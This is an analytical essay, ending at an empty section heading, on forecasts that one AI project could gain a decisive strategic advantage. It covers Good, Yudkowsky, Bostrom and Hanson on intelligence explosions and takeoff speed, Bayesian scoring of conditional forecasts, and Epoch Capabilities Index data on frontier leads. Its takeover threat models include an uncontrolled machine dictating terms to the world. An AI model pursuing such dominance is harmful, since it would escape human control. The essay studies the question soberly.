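# Forecasts of a decisive lead by one AI project: which premises failed and which remain untested

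## The forecast that one AI project would pull far ahead

The forecast of a decisive lead is the claim that one artificial intelligence project will get so far ahead of its rivals that none of them can restrain it. In the best-known version, a group builds a machine roughly as capable as a person, and the machine then improves itself faster than outsiders can follow. Whoever controls the machine, or the machine itself if nobody does, can then dictate terms to the rest of the world. Writers have put forward versions of this forecast since the 1960s, for most of that time to a small audience of philosophers, programmers, blog readers and a few economists. By 2024 the idea had reached policy debate in a changed form. Mateusz, writing in 2025 for the research organization Convergence Analysis, finds it in Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* and in *Machines of Loving Grace*,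 by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Both essays apply the idea to rivalry between states, above all the United States and China, whereas the older texts were about a single research project.

### The original texts

The statistician Irving John Good made the earliest of these forecasts in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, usually cited as 1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind, and the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

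Good's whole argument takes three sentences. He did not estimate how long the intelligence explosion would take, and he mentioned no rival projects. He expected mankind to be left behind but still favored building such a machine, and his paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one early. Anyone who cites him for the prediction that one project will beat the others is adding to his argument.

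Eliezer Yudkowsky added the claims that the rise would be fast and that it would have a single winner. In late 2008 Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and later a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, debated the economist Robin Hanson of George Mason University in a long series of blog posts. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects the exchange ("foom" is the debaters' word for the sudden rise). Yudkowsky argued that at some point in the development of AI we are likely to see a "fast, local increase in capability". He used "fast" to mean weeks or hours rather than years or decades. He used "local" to mean that one system would become vastly smarter than anything else around and able to quickly produce technology that would take people decades, probably including molecular nanotechnology (machinery that assembles materials atom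 by atom).

Yudkowsky developed the argument at greater length in a 2013 technical report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. The report examines the return on "cognitive reinvestment", which is how much more intelligence a system gains when it uses the intelligence it has to improve itself. In one passage, which the blog essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reproduces, he imagines minds that run a million times as fast as a human brain. They would get through a year of thought in thirty-one seconds, and the time from the birth of Socrates to the death of Turing in 20.9 hours. Yudkowsky thought such minds would not still need a year and a half, the traditional interval of Moore's law, to produce the next generation of computer chips. In his view, the historical rate reflects how much thinking people put into the problem, so it gives little guidance once the amount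 of thinking changes.

Yudkowsky treats whether the explosion would happen inside one system or across many as a separate question. *New report*, the outline he posted of the 2013 text, lists it under its own heading. The distinction matters because an explosion across the whole industry at once could leave no single winner, however fast it was. He ended the report by describing its subject as an open problem, which is more cautious than the 2008 posts usually are.

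Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, supplied the terms still used for this forecast. In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence* (2014), he asks whether one project could get far enough ahead to "dictate the future". He defines a *decisive strategic advantage* as technological and other superiority large enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination. A *singleton* is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the global level. Drawing on Bostrom's text, Katja Grace adds in *Superintelligence 7* (2014), her notes for an online reading group on the book, that the agency must be strong enough to solve all major global coordination problems. A singleton could be a tyranny, but it could also be a world democracy, a dominant AI, or a set of global norms with effective means of enforcing themselves.

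Bostrom distinguishes the two ideas because a project could hold the advantage and decline to use it. His example is the United States between 1945 and 1949, when it was the only nuclear power and may have been able to gain a decisive military advantage. Bertrand Russell was among those who favored threatening or launching a first strike to keep the monopoly. The government did neither, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb. In the reading group's discussion, Grace pointed out that the example is limited because the United States was already a large fraction of the world, and a small group inside it would have struggled to seize the same opportunity for itself.

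None of the three authors wrote about the kind of system that now leads the field, so some current terms need defining. Developers build today's large models mainly by *pretraining*, in which an algorithm adjusts a neural network's internal numbers (its parameters) until the network predicts an enormous body of text and other data well. Further training then enables the model to answer questions and carry out tasks. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used in all of this training, and it roughly indicates the size of the effort. A *frontier model* is one at or near the highest general capability that any model has reached at a given date.

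Pimpale recalls in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* that Yudkowsky and many of Bostrom's other contemporaries were at first skeptical of deep learning, which uses large neural networks, and thought explicit programming was more feasible. They imagined an AI closer to an old-fashioned chess engine. Such a program needs no long training run, so improved versions could follow one another quickly. Pimpale thinks this is why a rise over hours or weeks looked possible.

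### The length of the lead against the length of the takeoff

Bostrom's central argument is a comparison between two durations. One is the *takeoff*, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. He starts the clock when a machine matches a representative adult who has the information sources and technological aids of a developed country, and he stops it at strong superintelligence, a level vastly above the combined intellect of humanity. A takeoff is fast if it takes hours, days or weeks, and slow if it takes many years or decades. A moderate takeoff falls in between. (In the preceding chapter he draws the lines slightly differently, with fast ending at days and slow beginning at decades.)

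The other duration is the frontrunner's lead, which is how far ahead in time the best project is of the next best. If the lead is longer than the takeoff, the leader finishes its takeoff before its nearest rival begins. If the takeoff is much longer than the lead, several projects go through it together, and none may ever get far ahead of the rest. The forecast therefore depends on how long leads usually are, which Bostrom investigated by looking at six technology races between the superpowers.

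| Technology | First | Second | Bostrom's gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 months |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 | 36 months |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 month |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 months |
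| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 months |

The median gap is 20 months. Bostrom concludes that the lag between strategically significant projects is typically a few months to a few years, which is longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one. The spaceflight race fits less well than the others because its lead was only about as long as a takeoff of several weeks.

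Two of the lags also depend heavily on what counts as catching up. The 36 months for the fusion bomb fit the Soviet test of a two-stage weapon in November 1955, not the Soviet date of 1953 in Bostrom's own table. The one month for spaceflight ends with Alan Shepard's flight, which did not reach orbit. If catching up requires putting a person in orbit, as the leader had done, the lag is ten months.

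Six programs that the same two governments ran for military power or prestige are weak evidence for a claim about software. Bostrom recognized this and suggested that mathematical inventions might be a closer parallel, because they need no new physical plant. His example is public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. Academics discovered two of its most important schemes in 1976 and 1978. Cryptographers in the British government had known both since the early 1970s, so secrecy gave them a lead of a few years. Bostrom also noted that lags have shrunk over the long run (China kept silk production to itself for more than two thousand years) and that in many of the modern races the follower had help from spies or published information. Knowing that something is possible also helps a follower somewhat.

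His forecast for AI depends on the speed of the takeoff. He thinks it highly unlikely that two projects would be close enough to go through a fast takeoff at the same time. With a moderate takeoff, he thinks it could easily go either way, and with a slow one, he thinks it highly likely that several projects would go through in parallel.

Even if several projects go through takeoff at the same time, one could still pull far ahead, depending on how close together they are when they finish. Bostrom compares them to two cyclists on a steep hill. The distance between them grows once the leader passes the summit and speeds up on the way down. The summit stands for the *crossover*, the point after which the system's own work, rather than people's, drives most of its improvement. Suppose a takeoff lasts twelve months, nine up to the crossover and three from there to strong superintelligence, and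 one project starts its takeoff six months before the next. When the leader finishes, the follower is six months into its own takeoff and three months short of the crossover. The leader is still six months ahead, but the gap between the two systems' capabilities has grown. Bostrom thinks that gap would let the leader disable its competitors and make its position permanent.

His reason for expecting progress to speed up at the crossover is a schematic equation from the preceding chapter:

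dI/dt = O / R

Here I is the system's intelligence, O is the *optimization power* applied to improving it (design effort, weighted by quality), and R is its *recalcitrance*, or resistance to improvement. O comes mostly from people before the crossover and mostly from the system afterwards, when it rises with I. If O equals I and R stays constant, growth is exponential. If R instead falls in proportion to 1/I, growth is faster than exponential. In one of Bostrom's examples, outside effort doubles a system's capability every 18 months until the crossover. The next doubling takes 7.5 months, and within 18 months of the crossover the system is more than a thousand times as capable.

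If a rival follows the same exponential curve as the leader, six months behind, the ratio between the two projects stays constant, but on the steeper curve it keeps growing.

Bostrom offered these curves as illustrations. He had no measurement of recalcitrance near the human level and said its shape there was not well characterized. He had some reasons to expect recalcitrance to be low there. A project could buy more computers as soon as its system proved valuable, and a system that had only just learned to read well could read a library within weeks. He concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff looked more likely than a slow one, but that he could not rule out a slow one.

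### Five premises

The three authors' shared case can be divided into five claims, though they never list them. Each claim could be true or false independently of the others.

1. Few insights: a small number of key ideas separates existing AI from human-level AI.
2. Small team: a small group, perhaps one person, can find those ideas and turn them into a working system.
3. Secrecy: the project can keep its advances from rivals for long enough that the advances give it a lead.
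4. Fast recursive improvement: AI comes to do the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better still, and this carries it from human level to far beyond in a short time.
5. Compounding advantage: being ahead makes the next gain easier for the leader than for the followers, so that an early lead widens.

Good supplied the recursion in premise 4, without the short time, and nothing else on the list.

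Yudkowsky comes nearest to holding all five. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he still strongly emphasized insight in a later debate. He argued that the first transformative AI will come from someone who discovers how to make machines truly intelligent, with sheer size playing a lesser part, just as the Wright brothers did not get into the air by quadrupling the wingspan of an earlier failed airplane. The small team was close to a working plan for him, since the institute that employed him in 2008 hoped to build such a system itself with a few researchers. On secrecy, he thought that competitors who have different values and see themselves as racing for a "Holy Grail" will share less than ordinary scientists do. But in the exchange with Hanson, he said that recursivity, meaning the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own next round of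 work, and the self-improvement implied in cumulative advantage were "where I put most of my own attention".

Bostrom was much more guarded about the early premises. He wrote that AI might require a very large research program or might be within reach of a small group, and that a lone hacker "cannot be excluded". He thought this depended on the design. A system with many parts that all need careful tuning would require a large project, while one that depends on getting a few basic principles right could come from a small team, especially if most of the earlier progress had been published openly. He expected human-run projects to leak, and governments to watch, nationalize or steal the promising ones if they saw what was coming. His argument for secrecy applied mostly to the period after the machine becomes capable, because an AI has no disgruntled employees for a rival to poach or bribe.

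He argued for compounding with more conviction. He granted that imitation normally works against a leader, but argued that it does so only while the follower is close enough to understand what it is copying. A technology developer that falls too far behind may be unable to use the leader's latest methods on its own outdated systems, much as a cyclist who drops too far back loses the shelter of the riders in front.

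Hanson, who argued the other side in 2008, did not dispute that these were the right things to look at. His own list of what makes the best competitor in any field exceed the rest includes "lumpy design" (quality that depends on a few crucial choices), leaks of information, and cumulative advantage. Yudkowsky agreed with every factor on the list and proposed more. They disagreed mostly about how large each factor would be for AI.

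Hanson thought a single team was unlikely to pull far ahead because most tools need "thousands of small insights", which usually accumulate from a large community of builders and users. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who later became the leading defender of a gradual transition, argued in a dissent included in Grace's notes that a small group with a technological edge still does research more slowly than the rest of the world. A team with a billion-dollar budget would therefore need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else, which he called conceivable but unlikely.

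Even if all five premises hold, they establish only that one project would lead in capability, not that it could use that lead to dominate. Mateusz observes that the United States failed to get its way in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq against far weaker opponents. Pimpale adds that a new weapon may need slow and expensive physical experiments however clever its designer is, and that a victim with nuclear arms might still retaliate. Grace notes that the copies of one AI could together be more capable than all of humanity without giving anyone a decisive advantage, if different parties across society control different copies. She thinks new technologies usually turn out that way.

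### Two routes to a decisive lead

A project could reach that position in two ways, and they draw on different premises.

In one version of the forecast, the project already has a large lead when the takeoff begins. It makes a discovery its rivals lack, keeps it secret, and reaches human-level AI a year or more before anyone else. This requires the few-insights premise, because one group can't easily monopolize thousands of small improvements. It also requires secrecy for as long as the lead has to last. A small team helps, because it is easier to hide and its success is more likely to catch governments unprepared, but it isn't strictly necessary. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, most of them construction workers and building operators, and still finished four years ahead of the Soviet Union.

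Recursive improvement can be fairly slow on this route. If a project has a three-year lead, a two-year takeoff ends before the next project's begins. In AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo argued that a decisive advantage was possible without a fast takeoff, but granted that the Industrial Revolution was an awkward precedent. It concentrated power in a few nations at the leading edge of technology, but there were always several of them, and they kept each other in check.

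In the other route, the projects start nearly level, and the takeoff itself turns a gap of months or weeks into one that nobody can close. Bostrom's twelve-month example works this way. This route depends entirely on fast recursive improvement and compounding advantage, and both have to be strong. The number of insights and the size of the team hardly matter. The leader could be an enormous company with three similar companies just behind it, all using methods that everyone in the field knows.

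Secrecy still matters to some extent, because rivals must be unable to copy the leader during the takeoff. Bostrom thought that switching to a better approach could take a rival many months, even if it could watch the leader closely. One member of Grace's reading group found this hard to believe and asked why someone with access to the leader's code could not run it as soon as the leader did. Another member, Daniel Filan, replied that the rival might take a while to accept that its own technology was going to lose, and that the code might suit only the leader's particular computers. Both reasons are plausible, but neither would clearly cause a delay of many months, and on this route the leader may have only a few months.

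Because the routes depend on different premises, evidence can rule out one without ruling out the other. If building human-level AI turned out to take thousands of people and many freely circulating ideas, a large lead before takeoff would be very hard to get, but the argument about what happens to a small lead afterwards would be unaffected. If recursive improvement turned out to be slow, the mechanism that enlarges a small lead would be gone, but a project that already had a large lead could still succeed if that lead were larger than fast improvement would have required.

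## How to tell a failed premise from an untested one

Evidence counts against a premise only if the premise implied that something else would happen. This is hard to judge for several of the five premises because they describe a stage of AI development that may not have arrived. For example, the claim that AI will improve itself from human level to far beyond it in a few weeks is about a machine that does most of the research on its own successor. If nobody has such a machine, years of ordinary progress are not evidence for or against the claim.

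Claims of this kind are *conditional forecasts*, which have the form "if condition C comes about, then E follows". Hanson, Yudkowsky's opponent in 2008, explained how to score them in *Designing Fair Tests for the Hedeghogs* (2011), part of an online exchange about expert prediction at Cato Unbound. The economist John Cochrane had argued there that nobody can forecast politics and the economy well unconditionally, but that experts with one strong theory do very well at conditional forecasts, such as what a big stimulus would do to GDP. Hanson replied that anyone could check this by scoring only the forecasts whose conditions came true. This excludes many forecasts, so a study has to collect far more of them to tell good forecasters from bad ones.

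The forecast of a decisive lead is especially hard to test because it consists of five premises and there is only one history to test them against. We can't count how often one project gains a decisive lead, so we have to judge each premise by the details of that history, including whether the years before its main prediction went as the premise implied.

### The verdicts

Suppose an engineer forecasts that an old bridge will collapse if a truck of more than forty tons drives onto it. If a 45-ton truck crosses and the bridge stands, the forecast was wrong. If the bridge collapses under the truck, the forecast was right, though the engineer deserves less credit if the bridge was about to fall down anyway. If only cars ever use the bridge, the forecast gets no score. (In formal logic an "if ... then" statement counts as true whenever its first half is false, but nobody would praise an engineer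 for that.)

A prediction is harder to classify as failed or untested when, for example, a bridge is expected to collapse at forty tons and a 35-ton truck crosses it safely. If the bridge is expected to give way suddenly, we learn almost nothing from the crossing. But if the theory behind the prediction implies that cracks open at thirty tons, we can test it by checking the bridge for cracks.

The verdicts in the later sections follow the same pattern.

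| Verdict | Evidence it requires |
|---|---|
| Failed | The condition came about, and the predicted result did not appear in the time the forecast allowed. |
| Held | The condition came about and the predicted result appeared, where the opposing view made that result less likely. |
| Mixed | The condition came about, but parts of the premise fared differently, or good evidence points both ways. |
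| Partly triggered | The condition came about in a weaker form than the forecast assumed, so the results bear mainly on the weaker form. |
| Untriggered | The condition has not come about, and the record so far would look much the same whether the premise was true or false. |

The record is unclear for both "mixed" and "partly triggered" premises. A mixed premise has been tested, with conflicting results. A partly triggered premise has had only a milder test than the one originally described.

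Some of the premises need rewriting before they fit this scale. "A small group can build human-level AI" is only a claim about what is possible, so no number of large laboratories could refute it. The forecast depends on the stronger claim that a small group would get there before the large ones. The condition for that claim is that projects of very different sizes make a serious attempt, and the predicted result is that a small one is at or near the front. For fast recursive improvement, the condition is that AI does most of the research that produces better AI, and the predicted result is a takeoff of weeks or perhaps months. If AI did a good part of the research while people still directed it, the premise would be partly triggered.

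### What closeness between rivals does to a belief

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, provides a precise way to distinguish a failed premise from an untested one. The numbers in the examples below are invented.

Take the premise that an early lead compounds, and suppose a reader gives it a probability of 0.4. The reader then learns that the leading AI projects have stayed close together for several years. How much this matters depends on two further numbers. One is the probability of such closeness if the premise is true, say 0.5, since leads might compound slowly or a leader might stumble. The other is the probability of such closeness if the premise is false, say 0.9. The new probability is

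(0.4 × 0.5) / (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.9) = 0.20 / 0.74 ≈ 0.27

The reader has good reason to be less confident than before, but the premise is a long way from refuted.

Now take fast recursive improvement, again at 0.4, and suppose that AI has so far done very little of the research. People are then doing nearly all the work whether the premise is true or false, so the premise makes no difference to how close the rivals are. If closeness has a probability of 0.9 in both cases, the result is

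(0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.9) = 0.36 / 0.90 = 0.4

The reader's probability for the premise stays where other arguments had put it, as it would with any other pair of equal likelihoods. In terms of probability, calling a premise "untriggered" means that the evidence makes it neither more nor less likely.

If AI has taken over some of the research, the likelihoods should differ a little. Replacing the first 0.9 with 0.8 would move the reader from 0.4 to about 0.37. A defender of compounding might also argue that nobody has yet had a lead worth compounding, so the likelihood in the earlier example should be 0.8 rather than 0.5, which would again give about 0.37. Two people can therefore agree on the events and the arithmetic but reach different verdicts because they choose different likelihoods.

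Consecutive years of close rivalry are seldom independent tests, because whatever kept the projects close in one year was probably still keeping them close in the next. Applying the formula once for each year would therefore usually overstate the evidence. Three updates in a row at 0.5 and 0.9, for example, would lower the reader's probability from 0.4 to about 0.10.

### Why one failed premise need not sink the conclusion

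Five claims that are each fairly likely can be unlikely together. If five independent premises each have a probability of 0.7, the probability that all five are true is 0.7⁵, or about 0.17. The actual premises are not independent. For example, if a few insights suffice, a small team is more likely to find them, which raises the joint probability. It still can't exceed 0.7, because all five premises can't be more likely to be true than any one of them.

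A decisive lead doesn't need all five premises, however. A project could get one either by being far ahead before the takeoff or by going through a takeoff that enlarges a small lead. As a simplification, suppose the first route requires only two premises, few insights and secrecy, and the second requires only fast recursive improvement and compounding. If each premise still has a probability of 0.7 and the premises are independent, the probability that both premises hold for a given route is 0.49. The probability that both hold for at least one route is 1 − (0.51 × 0.51), or about 0.74.

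Suppose evidence then rules out the premise of few insights. That removes the route through a large early lead, and the total probability falls from 0.74 to 0.49. Someone who thought the forecast needed all five premises would go from 0.17 to zero on the same evidence. This simplification overstates the forecast's probability, because secrecy matters to some extent on both routes and even a large early lead has to be followed by some kind of takeoff.

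### How experts explain a missed forecast

People who have simply been wrong also say "the condition hasn't come about yet." The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied such explanations in *Expert Political Judgment* (2017, first published in 2005). He recruited some 280 people whose work involved forecasting, including economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists, and kept their names secret. Collins explains in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment* that the basic method was to have each participant rate three possible outcomes of an event from 0 to 10, with the ratings adding up to 10. One question might be whether a government would lose, retain or strengthen its position at the next election.

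The project ran for almost 20 years and collected about 28,000 predictions. Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner report in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011) that the average expert did only slightly better than random guessing, and slightly worse than a simple rule that always predicts more of the same. The worst forecasters, whom Tetlock called hedgehogs, applied one analytical tool to many subjects and often said things were certain or impossible. The better forecasters, his foxes, drew on many tools and were less sure of themselves.

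Tetlock then compared how far experts changed their minds when events went against them with how far they should have under Bayes' rule. Many defended their original belief by saying that the conditions for the forecast had not been met, that only the timing was off, or that the predicted event had almost happened. A summary of the book by CXO Advisory, an investment research publisher, also lists bad luck among these defenses. In an earlier chapter, *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics* (2002), Tetlock followed experts' reactions to conditional forecasts in real time. The experts generally tended to be overconfident and to keep beliefs that had done badly, especially if they strongly preferred simple theories and definite conclusions.

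Each of these defenses is sometimes correct. Someone who forecast that Quebec would vote to leave Canada could point out that the separatists lost the 1995 referendum by about one percentage point, which is better evidence for the forecaster's view than a heavy defeat would have been. The problem is using the defenses selectively. Forecasters who check the conditions only after a miss will find something wrong with them often enough that they never have to count a forecast as mistaken.

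The theory of an intelligence explosion uses one powerful idea to settle many questions, which is the kind of theory Tetlock's hedgehogs like. That is a reason to be careful with its defenders' explanations, but not a strong reason to think the theory is false. Tetlock's questions were about elections, growth rates and wars, and a machine that designs better machines would be a new kind of event.

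### When "untriggered" is a fair verdict

Whether the forecaster stated the condition beforehand matters a great deal. Gardner and Tetlock proposed in Cato Unbound that the two sides in a policy debate should specify in advance what they expect to happen, what evidence would settle the matter, and when they would agree to say "I was wrong." No one who forecast a decisive lead was that exact. Still, Bostrom wrote in 2014 that progress speeds up after the crossover, the point at which the system's own work drives most of its improvement. Someone who now says the crossover has not happened is therefore using a condition Bostrom stated in advance, rather than inventing one to rescue his forecast. But moving the crossover later each time AI took over another part of the research would be an excuse.

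A forecast can also fail in part when its condition isn't met by the expected date. Good thought that someone would probably build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Yudkowsky once expected his own small team to build one. Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, quotes Yudkowsky's 2001 forecast that their AI would "reach transhumanity sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010". Both forecasts of timing failed because no such machine arrived in time. The claim about what such a machine would do remains untested, but anyone who says so should add that Good and Yudkowsky expected it to have been tested by now.

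Some theories also make predictions about the period before the condition is met, as with the cracks in the bridge. In the debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky said that he and his colleagues tended to picture "a brain in a box in a basement". In this scenario, a small team adds some deep new insights to published science, works on them in isolation, and produces an AI smart enough to reprogram itself. Garfinkel takes this to mean that AI would have very little effect on the world until then, and that the team would need very little computing power. People can check both claims without waiting for an intelligence explosion. Bostrom's picture of two cyclists on a hill commits him to much less, because nothing unusual happens to the distance between them before the summit. So "untriggered" fits Bostrom's version better than Yudkowsky's.

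Bostrom's version is harder to refute partly because so little of it can be checked. If a takeoff lasted only a few weeks, it might be over before anyone could publish whether the premise held. That doesn't make the theory false, but it is a drawback and a reason to look hard for consequences that would show up earlier.

Critics can make the opposite mistake and treat years of close rivalry as if they refuted a claim about a later stage. If close rivalry early on is equally likely whether or not that claim is true, observing it does not change the claim's probability, however long it lasts. In Bostrom's twelve-month example, an observer of the first nine months would see one project six months ahead of another and no sign of the break that follows. Close rivalry is, however, evidence against the idea that a decisive lead would grow out of a large early one.

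### What early misses imply about the forecaster

When nobody can test a claim yet, readers often rely on their trust in the person making it. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, wrote his essay soon after Yudkowsky began saying publicly that misaligned AI (AI with goals its makers did not intend) was virtually certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel argued that people should not defer to Yudkowsky on this risk more than they would to anyone else who is smart and has spent a lot of time on it.

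Garfinkel based this on Yudkowsky's record. Until at least 1999, when he was about twenty, Yudkowsky expected transformative nanotechnology to arrive suddenly and cause human extinction by default. He guessed it would arrive by 2010 at the latest. He then planned for a small team to build advanced AI, which included designing a new programming language called Flare. Garfinkel counts the nanotechnology forecast and the team's timetable as predictions that "resolved negatively".

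Garfinkel puts the claims from the 2008 debate in a separate group of predictions that aren't yet known to be wrong but that he considers significantly overconfident. When Hanson pressed him on the size of the jump, Yudkowsky suggested that economic output could plausibly grow by twenty orders of magnitude in not much more than a week, once the AI had the relevant nanotechnology. Garfinkel lists among Yudkowsky's main reasons the small size of the human genome (under a gigabyte) and the large gap in achievement between humans and chimpanzees, which Yudkowsky attributed to a small improvement in the brain's architecture. Garfinkel thought a claim that extreme needed much better support. This kind of criticism can be made before the condition is met, because it concerns how confident a person was entitled to be at the time.

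The examples are not a fair sample, as Garfinkel himself said. He chose poor predictions on purpose, and wrote that a more comprehensive survey would surely give a more positive impression. (A later review of the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate reduced this problem by working through a single body of text.)

Several people objected in the discussion that followed. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, thought it was wild to leap from a mixed record to the conclusion about deference. Garfinkel replied that he did not mean to dispute whether Yudkowsky is an unusually innovative thinker, which is a separate question from whether his probabilities deserve unusual weight. A further reply accepted that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident but held that, on very large questions, there are so many possible ideas that trust in a thinker mostly helps people decide which ones to take seriously, and the exact probabilities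 matter less.

Another critic said Yudkowsky's early technical work shouldn't be called wrong just because today's AI looks different, since Yudkowsky had never claimed that other approaches couldn't work. Garfinkel answered that his reason was instead that nobody, as far as he could see, had built anything significant on that work in about fifteen years.

The same critic pointed out that events had moved opinion toward Yudkowsky's view, with far more people taking the danger from AI seriously than when he started. Garfinkel counted this in Yudkowsky's favor but doubted that it showed good calibration (probabilities that match how often things happen). He imagined someone who in 2020 gave a 50 percent chance of full-scale nuclear war within five years. After Russia invaded Ukraine, most people would raise their own estimates, but to a figure much nearer zero than 50 percent. The forecaster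 might have had a neglected insight and still have set the probability far too high.

After the discussion, Garfinkel wrote that in a second version he would either drop the overall claim about how much to defer to Yudkowsky or defend it more explicitly.

His narrower point is more useful for judging the premises. A reader who gives fast recursive improvement a probability of 0.4 mainly because Yudkowsky sounded sure of it should lower that number after learning about the earlier misses. There is much less reason to lower it if the reader reached 0.4 by thinking through Good's argument or Bostrom's equation, because a failed timetable from 2001 contains no information about how hard it is to improve a machine that is already as capable as a person.

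## Measuring a lead in months and in capability

Bostrom's argument compares the length of a lead with the length of a takeoff, so it requires a measurement of the lead. For the superpower races, he could compare the dates on which two countries reached a clear milestone, such as launching a first satellite. AI models improve with almost every release and have no single milestone that marks the end of the race. Measuring a developer's lead therefore requires placing its models and its rivals' models on a common scale.

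Imagine a graph with time along the bottom and ability up the side. One rising curve shows the leader's best model at each date, and a lower curve shows the follower's. The *capability gap* is the vertical distance between the curves on one date. The *calendar lead* is the horizontal distance, which is the time the follower needs to reach the level the leader has now. If L(t) and F(t) are the leader's and the follower's ability at time t, then

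capability gap = L(t) − F(t)

calendar lead = the time τ for which F(t + τ) = L(t)

Nobody knows τ until the follower has caught up, so analysts usually estimate it by how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. This estimate equals τ if both curves rise steadily at the same rate, but it is too small if the follower is about to stall.

When the leader releases a better model, the capability gap jumps that day, while the backward-looking lag grows by only one day.

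### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The most widely used common scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single score. Epoch AI, a research organization that collects data on AI, computes the index from results on more than 50 benchmarks, or standard tests. Epoch runs some of these tests itself and takes other results from model developers and the people who made the benchmarks. By mid-2026 the index covered 168 models released since the start of 2023.

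A plain average of test scores would not work, because few models have taken all the tests and some tests are much harder than others. The index instead estimates the ability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together, a method that examiners also use to compare students who sat different papers. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

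Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should get half the answers right. Epoch fits C, D and a together so that the predicted scores come as close as possible to all the known ones. The units are arbitrary, like degrees of temperature. Epoch fixed them by giving Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 a score of 150.

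Epoch AI estimates the uncertainty in a score by drawing random samples of the benchmark results, with repeats allowed, and refitting the index to each sample. The spread of the refitted scores gives an interval. In its data of September 1, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has the highest score, 162.5, with a 90 percent interval from 159.3 to 165.8. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro has 161.7, with an interval from 159.0 to 164.9. The intervals overlap too much to show which model is better. In the edition from earlier that summer, GPT-5.5 Pro led by 0.3 points.

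Subtracting one score from another makes sense only within a single edition, because new benchmarks and new models change the fit and so move old models' scores too. OpenAI's o3 scored 144.2 in Epoch AI's October 2025 edition and 147.1 in the September 2026 edition, although the model had not changed. Subtracting the older number from the newer one would show almost three points of progress where there was none, or about two and a half months' worth at the recent pace. The distance between two old models can also change. GPT-5's lead over o3 was 5.8 points in the 2025 edition and 2.9 in the 2026 edition.

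### How long leaders stay in front

OpenAI's GPT-4 had the top score for 352 days, from March 14, 2023, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on February 29, 2024. By Epoch AI's count, OpenAI's o1 had the next longest stay at the top, at 98 days. Seventeen models, starting with Claude 3 Opus, took the lead between February 2024 and June 2026, and their median stay was about seven weeks.

These figures make the lead look less stable than it was, because they count models rather than companies. When OpenAI replaced o1-mini with o1, the top model changed but OpenAI stayed in first place. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, a new model took first place 17 times between Claude 3 Opus and Claude Fable 5, but only nine of those changes put a different company first. OpenAI led from September 12, 2024, to June 9, 2026, except for two periods totaling about six weeks when Google was ahead.

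In the same data, the length of a lead also depends on what counts as catching up. After OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, no other company had a higher score until Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November, but xAI's Grok 4 came within 0.2 points of o3 in July. OpenAI's lead was therefore 216 days if a rival had to exceed o3's score, and 84 days if a near tie was enough. The length of GPT-4's year-long lead also depends on the rule, since Claude 3 Opus beat it by only about 0.3 points and both scores are uncertain by several points. Epoch ranks models by their best-estimate scores and does not require a significant difference. It notes that requiring one would moderately lengthen several models' time in the lead.

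By the end of August 2026, eight developers had a model within about seven points of the top.

| Developer | Best model | Released in 2026 | ECI (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | June 9 | 162.5 (159.3–165.8) |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | April 23 | 161.7 (159.0–164.9) |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | July 16 | 157.3 (154.7–159.7) |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 13 | 157.1 (155.2–159.6) |
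| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | August 2 | 156.4 (154.6–158.3) |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | August 12 | 156.2 (154.5–158.3) |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro | August 13 | 155.2 (153.5–157.2) |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | August 5 | 155.2 (153.4–157.8) |

Anthropic and OpenAI were level with each other and more than four points ahead of everyone else. They may have stayed level through the autumn. One newsletter from late November 2026 put the best public models of both companies at about 174, though that figure is secondhand. Epoch AI's trend line, extended to November 26, gives 168.6 for the next leading model, with a 90 percent interval from 165.0 to 174.7, so 174 is near the top of the expected range. We can't measure progress since summer by subtracting the summer figure of 162.5 from 174, because the two numbers may come from different editions.

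### Open-weight and Chinese followers

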